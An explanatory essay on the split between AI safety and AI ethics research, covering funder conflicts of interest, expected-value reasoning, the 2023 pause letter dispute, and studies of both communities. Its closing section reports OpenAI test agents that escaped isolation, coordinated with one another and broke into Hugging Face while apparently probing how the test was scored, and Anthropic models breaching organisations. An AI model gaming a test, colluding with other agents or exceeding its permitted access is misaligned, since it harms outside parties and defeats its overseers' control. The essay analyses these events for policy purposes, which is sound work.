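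Personal ties between funders and researchers are harder to remove than financial stakes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the $30 million grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

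Coefficient Giving requires staff to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might benefit from its grants. Its lawyers can then tell other approvers about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or require the staff member to step aside. These rules are sensible, but the *Conflict of Interest Policy* gives no figures on how often the lawyers use each measure. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the impression that it represents one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

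The sums involved are about to become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to alignment research, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

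TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that relying on this wealth is risky, because if AI companies' shares fell sharply, perhaps after a serious accident, the budget for scrutinising the companies would shrink just when people most wanted scrutiny. Donors can reduce that risk by selling their shares early and holding cash or other investments. But they would still have made their money from AI, and some would still have friends at the companies.

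At least one sizeable funder, the Astralis Foundation, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mainly on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia. It planned to raise its giving to about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient's.

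## How do priorities differ between present harms and long-run risk, and why?

Two people with the same budget for making AI less harmful might spend it differently, one on research into controlling a superintelligence and the other on audits of hiring software. They may agree about what today's systems can do and still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, whether to set priorities by multiplying that probability by the number of deaths, how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, and whether the harm comes mainly from faulty technology or from the people who build and use it.

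### What a small probability is worth

A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.001% chance amounts to 80,000. A funder must also consider how much of the risk her money would remove. Suppose she can fund either a safety project that would remove a thousandth of the risk or better medical software that would certainly save 1,000 lives. The safety project would save 80,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 1%, but only 80 if it is 0.001%.

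| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the safety project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 80 |

If she goes by expected deaths, she should choose the safety project if the probability is 1% and the medical software if it is 0.001%. Two funders with the same values and method can therefore reach opposite conclusions just by assuming different probabilities. Nobody can measure this probability, and the "thousandth" is also a guess.

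According to Bristow and colleagues, one root of the dispute is arguably disagreement over how likely it is that developers will be able to build agents that nobody can control. The safety community generally thinks they eventually will, while the ethics community tends to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This affects whether a costly regulation looks proportionate, and even whether someone who warns of extinction seems sincere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts said when asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that the current approach does not lead to general AI.

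Counting future people strengthens the case for the safety project. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Suppose that 10 trillion people would live after us if no catastrophe happened. A 0.001% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. The safety project would save 100,000 of them, far more than the medical software would save. But a funder who puts the chance at 1% prefers the safety project even if she counts only people alive today. To answer her, critics who reject longtermism must also dispute her probability or her method.

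Müller and Spielkamp dispute both in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They accept that future people matter and say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to false precision. Repeated trials can establish the probability that a coin lands on heads, but figures for advanced AI come from experts' opinions about something unprecedented.

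Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes over those with longer, more complicated ones, though they admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. Finally, they argue that dignity and rights are not quantities, so a method that adds up benefits cannot express the view that nobody may violate one person's basic rights to help others.

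The complaint about precision is a good reason not to rank projects by whether the risk is 1% or 2%, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a funder who refuses to name a probability still has to decide how much to spend. Rights do not always favour present concerns either, since an AI that killed everyone would violate everyone's rights. The argument from rights is most convincing against tolerating a definite wrong, such as jailing people based on a biased score, for the sake of a larger but speculative benefit.

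The safety community has a reply that needs no exact figure. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take precautions. This principle justifies some precautions but doesn't determine how many. Without a lower limit on probability, it would justify spending money on any catastrophe someone can imagine.

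### The pause letter and the reply

These disagreements became very public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, and the letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect products already on the market.

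The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" alongside the books by Bostrom and Christian. Three days after the letter appeared, DAIR (2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their two co-authors on that paper. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype". They objected that it focused on imaginary digital minds and addressed none of the harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

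They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work companies have taken. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

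The reply was not entirely fair to the letter, which asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda, called for liability for harm caused by AI, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But the letter did not mention data workers or artists, and a pause in training new models would not have changed existing ones.

The two sides also explained the problem differently. The signatories described labs caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand, and wanted time for experts to make the technology safe. Their critics saw AI's path as the result of decisions that companies make for profit, not as preordained. A few months of research might help if the cause is technical, but would change little if it is political, unless someone other than the companies decides what happens afterwards. The signatories accepted part of the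 political explanation, since they also wanted new regulators.

### The ideologies behind advanced AI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of ideologies they named TESCREAL in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL* expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They think talk of utopia and safety helps companies avoid accountability, and they would prefer systems with defined tasks that engineers can test.

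MIRI's history partly supports them, because its founders came from these circles and set out in 2000 to build a smarter-than-human machine. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is very informative about a loosely connected set of beliefs. Other critics say that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people advocating it believe.

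The second criticism is stronger, because the history of an idea may explain its appeal but cannot show that it is false. Gebru and Torres's argument is more effective against building general systems than against the fear of losing control of them. MIRI now agrees with them that nobody should build such systems, though for different reasons.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither camp. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In slides on the argument, which have the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades.

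*AI as Normal Technology* declines to put probabilities on these predictions. According to the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), it argues that insurers can price risks because they have actuarial data, but that estimates of catastrophe from AI have no comparable basis and make a poor guide to policy. It calls on governments to gather evidence, monitor risks and build resilience, for instance by protecting democratic institutions and taking measures that would help however AI develops. It takes accidents, misuse and misalignment seriously, but the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

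This makes them sceptical of the safety community's boldest proposals, but it does not commit them to everything the ethics community wants. A review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. AI's recent results in mathematics don't settle how fast it will spread, because a model can improve quickly while hospitals and courts take years to adopt it. Resilience is a sensible policy when nobody knows who is right, but it would work badly if AI systems, including those never released outside the company that built them, became dangerous before institutions had adapted.

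### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this claim in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports that the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

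One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that few of them were judging impact by expected deaths.

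This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but it doesn't show how years of such coverage affect a legislator or a foundation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

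Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that work on present harms and work on long-run risk hardly competed for money. She said donors worried about superintelligence would not otherwise pay for research on bias, and compared the funding to "two growing pies". She thought the two kinds of work did not compete much for staff either, since the problems attract different people. She did see competition for media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether.

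Coefficient Giving's rejection of proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk suggests that her point about donors is still right. It applies less well to governments. A parliament has limited time for AI bills, and a regulator that spends its budget on testing the largest models can't spend the same money on checking hiring software.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 presented at 12 conferences since 2020. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 27% had used only safety keywords, 22% only ethics keywords and 51% both.

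Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If safety and ethics specialists had ignored the boundary when choosing co-authors, the figure would have been about 50%, so the separation is real. But the calculation seems to leave out the mixed half, the researchers classed as working on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within their own field. For every 100 collaborations across the boundary, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 are 83.1% of the total of 591, which matches the main result without counting any mixed researchers. We can therefore learn little from it about people who work on both subjects. There may also be fewer of these people than it appears, since keywords can count someone as mixed because a safety paper mentions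 misinformation.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one to the other. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, since almost any academic network depends on a few prolific people. Another of their measures suggests that the fields are closer than the paper's title implies. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs.

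*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. It covers 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy.

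Ethics and safety researchers each work on some subjects that the other group rarely studies. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect in designing it, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which the ethics papers did not cover. The two groups study other subjects for different purposes. Both want to explain how a model reaches its answers, but ethics researchers mainly want someone to be accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure.

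The language of the two sets of papers has also become more alike over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose. Their method is also limited because abstracts are weak evidence of an author's values and a single reader can consistently misclassify papers.

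They distinguish four ways in which the communities deal with their disagreements:

- Radical confrontation: each side tries to discredit the other.
- Disengagement: researchers avoid the dispute and stick to technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: both sides attend the same conference but sit on separate panels.
- Critical bridging: they state where they disagree and work together on the problems they share.

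Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend bridging the divide between people who focus on present harms and those who focus on long-run risk. But they concede that confrontation can be useful, since a compromise can weaken a rule that ought to be strict. The 2023 exchange was mostly confrontation, though the reply to the letter named points of agreement.

### Would it help to drop the divide?

Bristow and colleagues think the two camps are partly stereotypes, and that using these stereotypes does damage. In the debates over climate change and COVID-19, sorting people into hostile camps made it harder to respond. People with mixed views can prevent this, because each side is more willing to listen to someone who shares some of its beliefs. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two communities support many of the same policies, think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and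 worry that design flaws will be harder to correct later.

Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. A researcher who stops using the labels "safety" and "ethics" may still have to choose between these aims.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead use their broad definition of AI safety to cover both communities. They want funders and regulators to judge all work to reduce harm from AI on its merits. This would be fairer to people who study bias or surveillance, but the funder with $10 million would still need a probability and a way to weigh different harms before she could compare an audit with research on superintelligence.

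Roytburg and Miller suggest a more practical step, a shared test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and treats different groups fairly. Safety and ethics researchers would then have to look at each other's results. If making a model more secure made it less fair, they would have to agree on how much of one to give up for the other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

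The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The bicycle that rode in circles also scored points in a way nobody intended, but it harmed no one outside the experiment.

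Safety researchers had warned of such behaviour for years, and it has now harmed a real company. This is a reason for anyone who considered loss of control purely hypothetical to give it more weight, especially as Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. It ended within days, and people could investigate it afterwards. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test works is very far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

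The break-in also fits the ethics community's explanation. OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how to contain the agents, while Hugging Face had no say and bore the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR had insisted that the builders of AI systems are accountable, not the systems themselves. That principle is easy to apply here, even though nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

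The accident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because better security might have prevented it and they expect such accidents from a normal technology. But it also supports the AI Futures Project's objection, because OpenAI was relying on control, which failed against agents that nobody had shown to be aligned.

A regulator can act on a case like this without estimating the chance of extinction or deciding how much future people count. In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to be liable for harm caused by AI, and their critics wanted builders to be accountable for what their products do. A law that made developers pay for damage their agents cause would give both groups part of what they asked for. It would help a job applicant rejected by biased hiring software only if it also covered that harm.
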